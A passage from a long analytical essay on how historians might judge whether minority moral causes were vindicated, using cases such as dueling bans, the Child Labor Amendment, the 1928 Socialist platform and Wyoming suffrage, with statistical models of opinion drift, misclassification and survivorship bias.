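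Collections of old text can also contain traces of later events. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, note that Talkie can name the US president of 1936. They filtered their training text more strictly and measured how improbable 2,344 historical events were under their model. The test showed that the cut-off largely held, but it did not measure whether the model's moral views matched anybody's.

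Even a model with a perfect cut-off would learn only from what people wrote and libraries kept. About 98% of the text that Luo and colleagues used came from books in Harvard's collections. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that the characters Talkie produced were mostly the well-off, literate people who published in the nineteenth century, including physicians, journalists and gentlemen. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* distinguishes claims about texts, claims about the way people argued in public, and claims about whole populations, and argues that these models describe surviving archives, not past minds. The models may well help a historian find out which arguments against a cause were common in print, but estimating how many people accepted those arguments is much harder.

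A better test would be to ask a model about questions that voters decided in referendums before its cut-off, after removing every report of the results from its training text. Success would show that the model could recover voters' opinions. It would show much less about whether a model could recover opinions in South Carolina in 1860, where more than half the inhabitants were enslaved and left almost no writing to learn from because the law forbade anyone to teach them to write.

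## Three meanings of vindication: adoption, endorsement and correctness

After deciding which causes to count, and which population's opinion made them minority causes, a historian still has to record how each one turned out. Adoption, endorsement and correctness call for different evidence. To check adoption, the historian reads the statutes and then finds out whether people followed them. Endorsement depends on opinion in a particular population at a particular date, so measuring it takes polls or rougher substitutes. Correctness is a moral question that historical records cannot settle, and it is difficult to say whether present endorsement is evidence of it.

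Adoption, endorsement and correctness do not guarantee one another. Compulsory sterilization became law in much of the United States, but hardly anyone now thinks it was right. Abolition was as right in early 1861 as it is now, yet no national majority wanted it, and Congress voted that year to protect slavery permanently. A cause can also have the public's approval without becoming law, as the campaign for a child labor amendment apparently did for part of the 1930s. The public probably often endorses things that are wrong, too, if Williams is right that nearly every society accepts something terrible. Current examples are hard to agree on, because anyone who names one is disagreeing with most people.

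Even adoption can mean either a change in law or a change in practice, and the two can happen decades apart. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 forbade states to deny anyone the vote because of race, but by Blackerby's account it went unenforced until after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Black suffrage therefore succeeded in 1870 if we look at the law, but about 95 years later if we look at who could vote in the South.

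### Causes that won after their amendments failed

In 1838 Representative William Graves of Kentucky killed Representative Jonathan Cilley of Maine in a duel at Bladensburg, Maryland. The quarrel had begun with a newspaper editor named Webb, who sent Graves to demand an explanation or an apology from Cilley. Cilley's explanation did not satisfy Graves, who fought in Webb's place, according to Bangor Public Library. On March 5 the House received a proposed amendment to bar anyone involved in a duel from federal office (reproduced in DocsTeach's *H.R. 8, Proposing an Amendment to the U.S. Constitution*). A few days earlier, Massachusetts legislators had begun preparing instructions to the state's members of Congress on what the Massachusetts Legislature's *Report and Resolves on the Subject of Duelling* calls a "savage, cowardly, and abominable" practice. John Long of North Carolina had already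 proposed an amendment against dueling itself in 1828, and the House tabled it, according to The Amendments Project (2023).

The 1838 amendment failed, but its supporters won much of what they wanted by other means. Congress outlawed dueling in the District of Columbia in 1839. Balkinization's *Dueling Disqualifications* (2023) quotes the 1868 constitutions of Mississippi, South Carolina, Arkansas and North Carolina, all of which barred duelists from state office. Mississippi also took away their right to vote. A historian who searched only the federal Constitution would record a defeat and miss these state provisions, which met nearly the same demand.

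Most southern states banned dueling, but Goodman Institute's *Dueling* (2024) reports that the bans had little effect. Following the historian C. A. Harwell Wells, it attributes much of dueling's decline to the Civil War, after which duels had little appeal for returning soldiers. Adoption only requires that the change happened, so dueling's opponents count as vindicated in this sense even if the war was the main cause. Sociologists who study protest often use stricter definitions of success.

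The Child Labor Amendment of 1924 would have let Congress regulate or prohibit the labor of anyone under eighteen. Reformers wanted it because the Supreme Court had struck down two federal child labor laws, in 1918 and 1922. The House approved the amendment by 297 to 69 and the Senate by 61 to 23, according to DocsTeach's *Joint Resolution Proposing an Amendment to the Constitution of the United States*, but fewer than the required three-quarters of the states ratified it. According to *Child Labor Amendment*, an article on the amendment's legal history, opponents included farm groups that wanted children to keep working on family farms, religious groups that feared federal control of education, and newspapers that didn't want to lose their delivery boys.

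Congress then outlawed much child labor without the amendment, through the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941. Harvard's *The Child Labor Amendment* calls the amendment "informally adopted" and says no other unratified amendment has that status. The amendment has no ratification deadline, so it could still take effect if ten more states ratified it, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2016).

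The new law was much narrower than the power the reformers had asked for. It exempted farm work and, by Harvard's account, left 70% of working children unprotected. The Harvard Crimson's *Child With a Hoe* put the number of unprotected children at 400,000 or more, and argued that effective regulation still had to wait for the amendment. Congress did not restrict children's farm work until 1966. The reformers' demand failed if it was for an amendment, succeeded by 1941 if it was for a federal ban on factory work by children, and has not yet succeeded if it was for an end to child labor. According to Harvard, the employment of migrant children is rising.

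Public endorsement may have come before the law. In the 1930s Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan proposed sending a revised child labor amendment to state conventions, because state legislatures were blocking a measure that had popular support. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center says views on child labor and federal power changed in the 1940s, but its example is the Supreme Court's reversal, and judges can change their minds before or after the public does.

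### The Socialist planks of 1928

In the cases so far, most people today would agree that the winning side was right. The economists Milton and Rose Friedman, who favored free markets and limited government, described a minority that won but that they thought was wrong. In *Free to Choose* (1980), they called the Socialist Party the most influential party in the United States in the first decades of the twentieth century, although it never got more than 6% of the presidential vote and got less than 1% in 1928. They wrote that "almost every economic plank" of its 1928 platform had since become law.

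This claim covers only the economic planks, not the whole platform. The Friedmans listed fourteen of them in an appendix, with a note on what had happened to each. Their notes describe three as unachieved or only partly achieved: the child labor amendment, an end to the contract system of convict labor, and a tax on the rental value of land held for speculation. That leaves 11 of 14, or 79%.

Some of the other notes are generous. The Socialists wanted to nationalize natural resources, beginning with coal mines and water sites, but the note cites only two federal water projects. They also wanted national ownership of railroads and communications, for which the Friedmans cite Amtrak, some freight lines, and a federal commission that regulates telephones and broadcasting but doesn't own them. Another plank was health insurance, which the government in 1980 provided mainly to the old and the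 poor. A stricter reader who didn't count these three planks as adopted would get 8 of 14, or 57%.

The Friedmans regretted the outcome. They thought Americans had forgotten that concentrated power is the greatest threat to freedom, and they hoped that opinion was turning. An admirer of Social Security could read the same appendix as a list of a small party's triumphs. The Friedmans and this admirer would roughly agree about adoption, but even if they agreed about every statute, they would still disagree about correctness.

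Legislatures also adopted parts of Milton Friedman's program. A writer for Econlib (2014) reviewed 14 government policies that Friedman had opposed in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) and reported substantial progress toward his position on many of them. For example, most legal limits on bank interest rates had been repealed, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, had been abolished. Friedman and the Socialists disagreed about how much of the economy the government should control, so the adoption of parts of both programs can't be a sign that both were correct.

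Whether the Socialists won depends on which demand we count. In its platform, the Socialist Party (1912) presented its proposed reforms as ways to strengthen workers for their "ultimate aim, the co-operative commonwealth". The party never achieved that aim. By 1928 it was trying to attract middle-class liberals, which Moissaye Olgin, a Communist and former member, denounced in *The Socialist Party Offers Itself* (Olgin, 1928). A party that moves its demands closer to what others already accept will probably see more of them become law. Its high adoption rate would then be due as much to the modesty of its demands as to its foresight.

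### Winning for other people's reasons

Legislators can also adopt a demand without accepting the case for it. Wyoming Territory gave women the vote in 1869, about fifty years before the Nineteenth Amendment. According to *Right Choice, Wrong Reasons*, a history of the decision, the territory's legislators, all Democrats, wanted publicity that would attract settlers, especially women, because there were six men for every woman. They also hoped the new voters would be grateful to their party, and many expected the Republican governor to veto the bill and embarrass himself. Some argued that if Black and Chinese men could vote, then white women should too. Others simply thought it was right. According to National Geographic's *Woman Suffrage*, one man told the historian C. G. Coutant that giving women the vote was right and just, and another told him it would be a good advertisement for the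 territory.

The party's plan backfired. The governor signed the bill, many women voted Republican in 1870, and the next legislature came within one vote of repealing the law over his veto.

Americans who had argued for women's equality since the 1840s still got what they asked for in Wyoming, so their cause was vindicated in the sense of adoption. This is little evidence that their arguments were good, because a legislator who wanted publicity would have voted the same way whether the case for equality was strong or weak. Similarly, supporters of the Child Labor Amendment shifted their argument in the 1930s from children's welfare to the jobs that cheap child labor was taking from men. The reformers who had wanted to protect children gained allies who may not have cared much about that.

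The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah thinks this happened in some of the most admired reforms. Princeton Alumni Weekly reports his view that the campaigns against dueling, foot-binding and the Atlantic slave trade won by appealing to honor rather than to right and wrong. The political theorist Sharon Krause (2011), reviewing *The Honor Code by Kwame Anthony Appiah*, describes his example of Kang Youwei, who campaigned against foot-binding in China. Kang mentioned the suffering it caused but mainly told the emperor that it made the country look ridiculous abroad.

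There are two reasons to be cautious about this. Krause argues that honor, properly understood, includes living up to a code of principles, so a person moved by honor may be partly moved by morality. A reviewer in New Humanist objects that religious arguments were central to both sides in all three struggles. As Hamilton College's *Appiah Addresses Changing Codes of Honor in Levitt Lecture* summarizes it, Appiah's claim is that moral arguments were not enough, so they may still have been necessary.

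The adopters' motives matter a great deal to someone who treats adoption as a sign that a minority's reasoning persuaded people, but not to someone who wants to know how often unpopular demands turn out to be right.

### Right by luck

The minority's own reasons can be bad too. People are justified in a moral view if the reasons and evidence they have support it, and they can be right without being justified. William Bright, the saloonkeeper who introduced Wyoming's suffrage bill, was a main backer of the argument that white women deserved the vote if Black and Chinese men had it. A year earlier he had chaired a meeting to which only Democrats who opposed votes for Black people were invited. The same prejudice led him to a correct view about votes for women and a wrong one about votes for Black people. If it had been his only reason for supporting women's suffrage, he would have been right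 by luck, but he also had a better one. In 1902 he told a women's rights convention that he had thought his wife "as good as any man".

When there are many dissenters, luck can look like foresight. If 1,024 people each answered ten yes-or-no moral questions by tossing a coin, on average one of them would get all ten right. Later generations who had heard only of that person would probably admire them as a moral prophet, but their chance of being right about an eleventh question would still be 50%.

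A careful person can also be justified but wrong if the evidence available at the time was misleading. A vindication rate based on correctness counts a dissenter who was right by luck as a success and a careful one who was mistaken as a failure. That is fine for estimating how often unpopular views are true, but to judge how well a particular group reasons, we would also need to know why its members held their views.

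### Large effects and good ones

People often call a movement successful just because it changed a lot. An online discussion of movements that had succeeded in changing a system started with a list that included Prohibition and the creation of the Soviet Union. One participant objected that a large change shouldn't count as a success unless it was good, at least by the movement's own standards. The participant suspected that the environmental movement had damaged its own goals, partly by opposing nuclear power. The participant also argued that it is much easier to have some big effect than a particular intended one, so choosing movements by the size of their effects mostly selects those that did whatever was easiest.

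Another participant answered that the French Revolution could be called successful even if it hurt the average French person more than it helped, because it accomplished an aim. The participant also thought that people who want good policies might learn from those who lobbied successfully for bad ones.

That reply is reasonable for anyone studying tactics. It doesn't help someone who cites past successes to show that unpopular moral views deserve a hearing, because those successes would include compulsory sterilization as well as abolition. Requiring that a change was good by the movement's own standards doesn't solve the problem, since the eugenicists got much of what they wanted and were wrong to want it. Only correctness excludes them, but it requires the historian to make moral judgments, so two historians with different values can get different rates from the same cases.

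The table below applies the three senses to eleven demands, chosen to illustrate the distinctions and not to estimate a general rate. A demand counts as adopted if it was ever adopted, even if that was later reversed. It counts as endorsed if most of the public in the country concerned approves of it today, so a demand that most people have never heard of is not endorsed. Most of the endorsement entries are informed guesses, not poll results.

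| Demand | Adoption | Endorsement | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| End slavery in the United States | yes | yes | yes |
| Sterilize people judged unfit | yes | no | no |
| Recognize Christ in the US Constitution | no | no | disputed |
| Bar duelists from federal office by amendment | no | no | disputed |
| End dueling | yes | yes | yes |
| Ratify the Child Labor Amendment | no | no | disputed |
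| Ban factory work by children | yes | yes | yes |
| Provide public pensions and unemployment insurance | yes | yes | disputed |
| Replace capitalism with a cooperative commonwealth | no | no | disputed |
| Give women the vote in Wyoming | yes | yes | yes |
| End foot-binding in China | yes | yes | yes |
| **Number vindicated** | **7 of 11** | **6 of 11** | **5 to 10 of 11** |

The dueling and child labor campaigns each have two rows, one for the amendment and one for its aim. Leaving out the two aims would lower the adoption rate from 64% to 56% (5 of 9), and leaving out the two amendments would raise it to 78% (7 of 9).

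## Judging past causes by present values

Anyone who fills in the correctness column of that table has to use today's moral views, which some of the causes in the table helped to form. Most Americans think slavery was wrong, partly because the abolitionists won and later generations grew up under the new laws. If "vindicated" means "we now agree", we are judging the abolitionists by an opinion they helped to create. A bad cause would gain the same advantage by winning. A reader of Caplan (2016), a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan, wrote that if Germany had obtained atomic weapons in about 1941, Nazi beliefs would have been on the "right side of history".

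In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a skeptic's argument that people who accept the prevailing values of their time will, almost by definition, think those values better than earlier ones. Someone with the values of ancient Sparta, or of a Virginia planter before the Civil War, would think that we had gone wrong. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, distinguishes the question of what would make a change an improvement from the question of whether any change has met that standard. Historical records can help answer only the second question.

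### Thirty changes of mind and no discoveries

Schwitzgebel considers a theory in which a society's values shift at random and people endorse whatever values they end up with. To see what such a society would believe about its own past, suppose there are 100 yes-or-no moral questions, and a majority disagrees with a minority on each. Over a century, the majority and minority views on each question have a 30% chance of changing places, regardless of which view is right.

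After a century, majority opinion has reversed on about 30 questions. Historians find 30 minorities whose views most people now share and calculate a vindication rate of 30%, even though nobody in this society has discovered anything. They can also name the early leaders of each cause and describe the hostility those leaders faced.

The society would also seem to have improved steadily. Agreement with the present majority rises from about 53 of the 100 questions three centuries ago to 58 two centuries ago, about 70 one century ago and all 100 today. The figure for two centuries ago is 58 because the majorities then and now agree on a question if it flipped twice or not at all (0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58). People in any other century would find the same rise toward their own values.

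Now suppose that every question has a correct answer and that the majority began with 60 of them right. Random flips would overturn about 18 right answers and 12 wrong ones, leaving the majority with 54 right. Of the 30 vindicated minorities, 12 (40%) would have been right. Minorities were also right on 40% of the original 100 questions, so later agreement with a minority would be no evidence that it was right.

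Few people think opinion changes this randomly. But the model produces a 30% endorsement rate without any learning, so a rate of that size can't by itself show that a society learned something.

### Correcting for an unreliable judge

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The test's sensitivity is the chance that it detects the disease in someone who has it, and its specificity is the chance that it is negative for someone who doesn't. For moral causes, sensitivity is the chance that people today endorse a correct cause, and specificity is the chance that they reject an incorrect one.

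The causes that present opinion endorses are a mixture of correct and incorrect ones, so:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, work through the steps and arrive at:

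true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose present opinion endorses 30% of the minority causes on some list, and that its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, meaning it endorses 80% of the correct causes and rejects 80% of the incorrect ones. The true share of correct causes is then (0.3 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.8 − 1), or about 17%. Out of 100 causes, we would endorse about 13 of the 17 correct ones and 17 of the 83 incorrect ones, so more than half of the causes we endorse would be mistaken.

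The table shows how the result varies when the observed rate stays at 30%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate | Share of endorsed causes that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 30% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 17% | 44% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | could be anything | same as the true rate |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | impossible | none |

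The correction can raise the rate as well as lower it. In the fifth row, people rarely endorse a bad cause but fail to endorse half of the good ones, so the true rate is higher than the observed one.

The sixth row shows the random society, which came to endorse 12 of the 40 correct minority views (30%) and kept rejecting 42 of the 60 incorrect ones (70%). Its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, so the formula divides by zero. Such a society endorses 30% of the causes on any list, however many are correct, so its verdicts carry no information.

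The formula gives −50% in the last row. A judge with those error rates would endorse at least 40% of any list, so an observed rate of 30% rules them out. We can use an observed rate to exclude some combinations of error rates, but we can't determine from it which of the others is right.

Epidemiologists estimate a test's sensitivity and specificity by comparing it with a more accurate test. Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Another team had compared the rapid test with a more accurate laboratory test and estimated the rapid test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969. The corrected estimate of HIV prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error was this large mostly because the comparison included only 32 people without HIV.

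We have no experiment that shows whether a moral view is correct. If we share present opinion and judge it by our own convictions, it will score 100%. We could limit the check to cases that seem beyond dispute, such as slavery, but a good record on the easiest cases is weak evidence of a good record on the disputed ones.

If two populations made errors independently, a historian could use the rate at which they disagree to estimate how often each is wrong. For example, if each misjudged 20% of causes, they would disagree about 32% of them (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). But populations that learned their values from one another will share many of their mistakes, so they will disagree less and seem more reliable than they are.

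### Convergence and what might explain it

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that present moral opinion is much better than chance. He accepts that we can't show our culture is reliable by assuming its moral beliefs are correct, which he calls "bootstrapping", so he starts from how societies have changed. He argues that over the centuries they have moved toward liberalism, by which he means treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Every country has now outlawed slavery. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now.

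Huemer gives three reasons for thinking this was not a random walk. The changes on different issues fit a single moral outlook, they have gone in the same direction for centuries, and they have affected nearly every society.

Huemer explains these changes by supposing that some people in each generation are a little less biased than the rest and notice some of their society's errors, though seldom all of them. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, who were too far outside the norms of his culture. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they reason better than their opponents and hold more influential positions. The next generation starts from the improved view and corrects it further. On this account, slavery's injustice helps to explain its abolition, because people tend to notice grave injustices eventually and then abolish them.

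If Huemer is right, sensitivity and specificity add up to well over 1. In *Are Social Elite Moral Experts* (2016), Schwitzgebel was inclined to accept Huemer's general view but questioned his claim about influential reformers. A good reason to question it is that scientists and officials used their influence to spread eugenics, a mistaken cause.

In *Contra Huemer On Morals*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) challenges all three reasons in a dialogue between two invented characters. On the spread of values across societies, one character points out that important people in France, Russia, China and Nigeria all wear neckties because they copied the habit. India's parliament resembles Britain's for a similar reason. If countries also copied their values, agreement among fifty of them is little stronger evidence than the view of one.

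Abolition may be an example of a past cause judged by present values. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that interviewed the historian Christopher Brown on its podcast, people questioned slavery in many civilizations, but an enduring and successful campaign against it arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Brown infers that abolition was not inevitable. Huemer would have much stronger evidence if moral traditions outside the West independently reached similar conclusions.

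Alexander's character notes that the West colonized more and more of the world for centuries after about 1450. Someone using Huemer's method in 1750 might have concluded from this trend that colonialism was a moral truth. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post similarly described random walks with momentum, in which a change in one direction makes further change in that direction more likely. Such a walk looks purposeful even though chance set its initial direction.

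The economist Robin Hanson (2015), in *Testing Moral Progress*, thinks that rising wealth explains the coherence of the changes. Richer nations score higher on one of the two main factors by which national values differ, and a nation's score rises as it gets richer, suddenly so if it suddenly gets much richer. He argues that this factor covers most of the changes Huemer lists. If one underlying cause moved opinion on slavery, war, torture and votes for women, then the agreement among those changes counts as one observation rather than four.

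Huemer had considered a version of this, in which a gene makes people liberal when their society is rich. He replied that humans have lived in rich societies too briefly for such a gene to evolve. This reply doesn't address Hanson's claim, because Hanson says only that values vary with wealth and admits that nobody can fully explain why.

Hanson's other main objection, that steady trends in people's views are a sign of something other than learning, seems weaker to me. A perfectly rational learner's beliefs should follow a random walk, because someone who can predict that they will soon favor democracy more should favor it more already. But Huemer's reformers and their neighbors are biased and slow to give up the views they grew up with, and people like that could learn the truth steadily and predictably.

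Wealth could also have made moral opinion more accurate. Alexander's character argues that Northerners found it easy to condemn slavery because they lived where cotton wouldn't grow. People with less to gain from a practice may judge it more fairly, so prosperity may remove a source of error. But prosperity could also make people forget obligations that poorer societies were right to take seriously. Hanson's correlation fits both possibilities. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster concludes in *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019) that the historical record fits better with the view that no moral truths exist independently of what people think. If he is right, a correctness rate can only be calculated relative to somebody's values.

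Schwitzgebel outlines a test that would at least detect whether moral change is random. Researchers would survey moral values in many cultures over several centuries, looking for values that societies seldom abandon once they adopt them. In the model of 100 questions, about 9 of the 30 flipped questions should flip back during the next century. At most one flips back in only about 1 in 3,000 runs, so chance would be a very poor explanation for such a result. The survey would be hard to do well, and a positive result would not show why the values lasted. A colleague suggested to Schwitzgebel that history might favor values that suit capitalism, which would produce a lasting trend even if those values were not morally better.

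### How opinion changed

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell distinguish several types of progress, including "proper de-moralization", in which people stop condemning something that was never wrong. Their chapter *De-Moralization and the Evolution of Invalid Moral Norms* argues that needless prohibitions still restrict people through their consciences after the legal penalties have gone. Removing these prohibitions is progress, they write, "at least for any conception of moral progress that values liberty". A society that valued purity more than liberty could call the same change a decline.

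A historian can call a minority vindicated with much less reliance on present values when the prohibition it rejected depended mainly on a false factual claim. For example, nineteenth-century doctors warned that masturbation caused insanity, which is false whatever one thinks of liberty.

In a review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard finds it undeniable that general progress over recent centuries has been vast. But much of that progress consists of better health and less poverty, and people can become healthier and richer without becoming better judges of right and wrong. According to another review, by Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly, recent theorists have stopped declaring moral progress inevitable and have turned to psychology and to economic and public health trends.

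Philip Kitcher wants to know how societies can improve their moral views more reliably. *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* explains that he studies past cases of progress, then proposes a method for dealing with moral problems. In *Moral Progress* (2021) he distinguishes problems of exclusion, in which people ignore the complaints of the oppressed, from problems of false consciousness, in which the oppressed have absorbed their society's judgments and don't complain. He proposes that societies listen to the complaints and regularly review which ideals and identities they consider suitable for which groups.

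In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a podcast from the Prindle Institute for Ethics, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson similarly likens moral inquiry to science, with "experiments in living" and techniques for removing bias. She thinks abstract argument did little to change slaveholders' minds, because they could accept the Golden Rule and still dispute how it applied to slaves.

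The University of Bath summarized one of Anderson's lectures in *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. The summary opens with John Newton, a deeply religious man who took part in the slave trade without moral scruples. He looked back on it with horror only later in life, after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. Anderson argues that movements like theirs change people's norms by setting up new ways of living that confirm their moral claims.

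Somebody still has to decide whether an experiment in living succeeded, and a eugenicist could have called California's sterilization program a success. Kitcher and Anderson can answer that the officials who ran it did not treat the objections of the people they sterilized as evidence. In the campaign for abolition, by contrast, former slaves were prominent. A historian who counted a cause as vindicated only if the people most affected had a say would probably include fewer bad causes by mistake.

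This rule can't be applied directly to animals or future generations, because they can't complain. Diagnosing false consciousness is also risky, because reformers can attribute it to any group that doesn't want their help. And the rule itself assumes that the people a practice affects deserve a hearing, a moral view that many past societies would have rejected.

### Doubts about hindsight

The British historian Herbert Butterfield called the habit of judging the past by the present the "Whig interpretation of history." In his 1931 book *The Whig Interpretation of History*, he criticized historians who sorted people into friends and enemies of progress and treated their own society as its goal. For example, he disagreed with Protestant historians who credited Martin Luther with religious liberty, arguing that Luther never intended it and that it came out of a long conflict between Protestants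 and Catholics.

Historians who assign modern views to minorities who never held them would inflate a vindication rate, because the count would include successes for causes that nobody supported at the time. Defining each cause by what its supporters said then avoids this. Butterfield's criticism concerns how historians work, so it can be right even if modern values are better than older ones.

Caplan also doubts the verdicts of future historians. When critics told him that history would judge him, he replied that historians would do the judging. He trusts them on narrow factual matters, because evidence accumulates and emotions cool, but not on large questions. He cites leading US history departments, where Democrats outnumber Republicans by more than 30 to 1. He says most historians were liberals years before they studied history seriously, so their studies can't explain their politics.

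The ratio shows that historians share an outlook, and Caplan's reasons for thinking that outlook mistaken depend heavily on his own views about economics. But a shared outlook does make historians' agreement weaker evidence that they are right, because their judgments are less independent. It may also influence which minorities they choose to write about.

Hanson has more recently argued that modern values are drifting. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying that humans progressed because groups copied one another's behavior and natural selection favored the behavior that worked. This process requires enough variety and selection to keep up with drift and environmental change. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he argues that wealth, health and peace have weakened selection and let people return to the moral preferences of foragers. He also thinks the cultural activists we most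 admire have increased the drift, since most of the changes they wanted had little to do with helping a culture survive.

Hanson judges values by whether they help a culture survive, but a value can do that and still be wrong. Conquest and slavery helped some empires grow, so his argument gives no reason to think that abolition was a mistake. It does weaken the case for trusting present opinion, because if comfort lets people indulge preferences they already had, they could easily mistake the result for moral insight.

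### Standards that depend less on the present

A historian could judge reformers by what they said they were trying to achieve. The eugenicists got their laws, but they wanted the laws in order to improve the population's heredity. Consider a recessive condition, which appears only in people who inherit the gene from both parents, and suppose that it affects one person in 10,000. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, sterilizing every affected person in every generation would take about 41 generations to halve the condition's frequency. That is roughly a thousand years. For such conditions the policy fails by its supporters' own standard, without any appeal to modern views about bodily rights. (It would work much faster against a condition that a single copy of a gene causes.)

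This method can't show that an aim was bad if the reformers achieved it. It is also little help in judging causes like the Christian Amendment, because ratification alone would have given the supporters what they wanted.

Historians can also ask whether a reform followed from principles that its opponents already accepted. Americans who believed that all men are created equal had trouble defending slavery. But James Jackson used the Bible to defend it, and most abolitionists accepted the Bible too. The values of a period often support both sides, so the historian has to choose which values to emphasize.

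Predictions are easier to score, since the two sides can agree beforehand on what would count as success. Caplan offers to bet against critics who say that he will revise his views. Historians could check many predictions made in past disputes, although the winners of the moral argument did not always make the better ones. Thomas Tucker's warning of a civil war over emancipation came true, but that did not justify slavery, because predictions test only the factual claims in a moral argument.

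Changes of mind are useful evidence when they are hard to make. A former slave trader who condemned the trade had to admit to a terrible wrong, so his testimony is stronger evidence than that of people who had nothing to regret. But people have also made sacrifices for causes that later generations rejected. A historian would have to count the people who left each cause as well as those who joined it, and do so as carefully for failed causes as for abolition.

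## The forgotten causes of nineteenth-century America and Britain

Failed causes are harder to study than successful ones because hardly anyone remembers most of them. This survivorship bias inflates the estimated vindication rate by an amount that depends on how much more often people remember successes than failures.

### How forgetting changes the rate

The calculation is simplest with odds, meaning the number of successes divided by the number of failures:

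remembered odds of success = true odds × (chance that people remember a success / chance that they remember a failure)

Suppose 1,000 causes arose, of which 50 succeeded and 950 failed. If people remember 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, they remember 45 successes and 95 failures. They will think that 32% of causes succeeded (45 of 140), when only 5% did. The apparent odds of success are nine times the true odds because successes are nine times as likely to be remembered.

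The remembered rate depends only on that ratio and the true rate, so people with much worse memories, who recall 9% of successes and 1% of failures, will also arrive at 32%. The table shows the remembered rates that other ratios produce from a true rate of 5%, then the true rates they imply when the remembered rate is 60%.

| Chance of remembering a success, compared with a failure | Remembered rate if the true rate is 5% | True rate if the remembered rate is 60% |
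|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 3% | 75% |
| The same | 5% | 60% |
| 3 times as high | 14% | 33% |
| 9 times as high | 32% | 14% |
| 50 times as high | 72% | 3% |

A ninefold ratio can come from two smaller biases, because biases at different stages multiply. Suppose successful causes are three times as likely as failed ones to leave papers that a library keeps. If historians are also three times as likely to write about a success as about a failure with equally good papers, the overall ratio is nine.

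The bias can also run the other way, as in the first row. People remember notorious failures such as Prohibition and forget successes that have come to seem ordinary. Victorian Britons argued for decades about whether a widower should be allowed to marry his dead wife's sister. Parliament permitted it in 1907, and few people now know that it was ever illegal. Someone who lists past causes as a warning against moral enthusiasm could therefore include too few successes. Nobody seems to have measured the ratio for moral causes. Doing so would require a list of failures compiled before people forgot them.

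### Reformers of the 1840s

In an 1844 Boston lecture, reprinted in Standard Ebooks' *New England Reformers*, the essayist Ralph Waldo Emerson looked back on twenty-five years of reform. He mentioned abolitionists, socialists and temperance societies, along with people who thought everyone should farm, who saw the use of money as the root of evil, or who refused to eat bread made with yeast. Some wanted to free the ox from the plough, and others blamed marriage for society's ills. Emerson also announced a society to protect worms, slugs and mosquitoes, probably as a joke.

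He thought each of these movements had done some good but found the reformers one-sided. He told them not to be vain about their "one objection", because marriage, property, diet and trade were all about equally flawed.

Nathaniel Hawthorne published his story "Earth's Holocaust" the same year. In it, a crowd gathers on a western prairie to burn everything that reformers object to, including liquor, tea, coffee, weapons, gallows, money and marriage certificates. A sinister bystander remarks that the fire will change nothing unless they also find a way to purify the human heart. According to *Reform*, a scholarly essay on the history of the word, this was a common criticism at the time, but it overlooked how hard reformers worked to change individuals' feelings. The essay also mentions the American socialist Albert Brisbane, whose organization avoided the name "Reformer" because people had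 abused it so much.

Brisbane was the leading American follower of Charles Fourier, a French thinker who wanted people to live in small communities and do work that suited them. The Nation's *What America’s 19th-Century Reformers and Radicals Missed*, a review of a book by the literary scholar Philip Gura, reports that Fourier expected people to live to 144 and the sea to turn into a kind of lemonade. Americans founded some 60 communities in the 1840s to remedy or escape the ills of industrial society. The most famous, Brook Farm near Boston, adopted Fourier's ideas after a few years. Its founders bought 170 acres before finding out that the land was no good for crops, and the community collapsed after a fire in 1846.

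Gura's book profiles seven reformers. Most readers will have heard of Henry David Thoreau and the militant abolitionist John Brown. Another of the seven, William Batchelder Greene, wanted to replace paper money, gold and silver with credit backed by real estate. The reviewer says that Greene and his plan are mostly forgotten.

Several of the period's fringe reforms don't belong in a count of moral causes. Phrenologists claimed to read people's characters from the shape of their skulls, and supporters of the water cure treated illness with baths and wet sheets. Both movements relied on factual claims, so their failure is little evidence about moral dissent. Spelling reformers mainly wanted to save people time and effort. They were unpopular enough that a 1930s encyclopedia, quoted in Beales's *The Idea of Reform in British Politics* (1999), listed them among people with "psychopathic traits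 of the personality".

Other fringe reformers did make moral demands. Sylvester Graham, a minister, told people to eat coarse whole-wheat bread and give up meat, alcohol and spices, partly because he thought stimulating food led to lust. The founders of communal settlements thought competition for wages and profit was wrong. Sabbatarians wanted laws against Sunday work and trade, and anti-vivisectionists wanted to end experiments on live animals.

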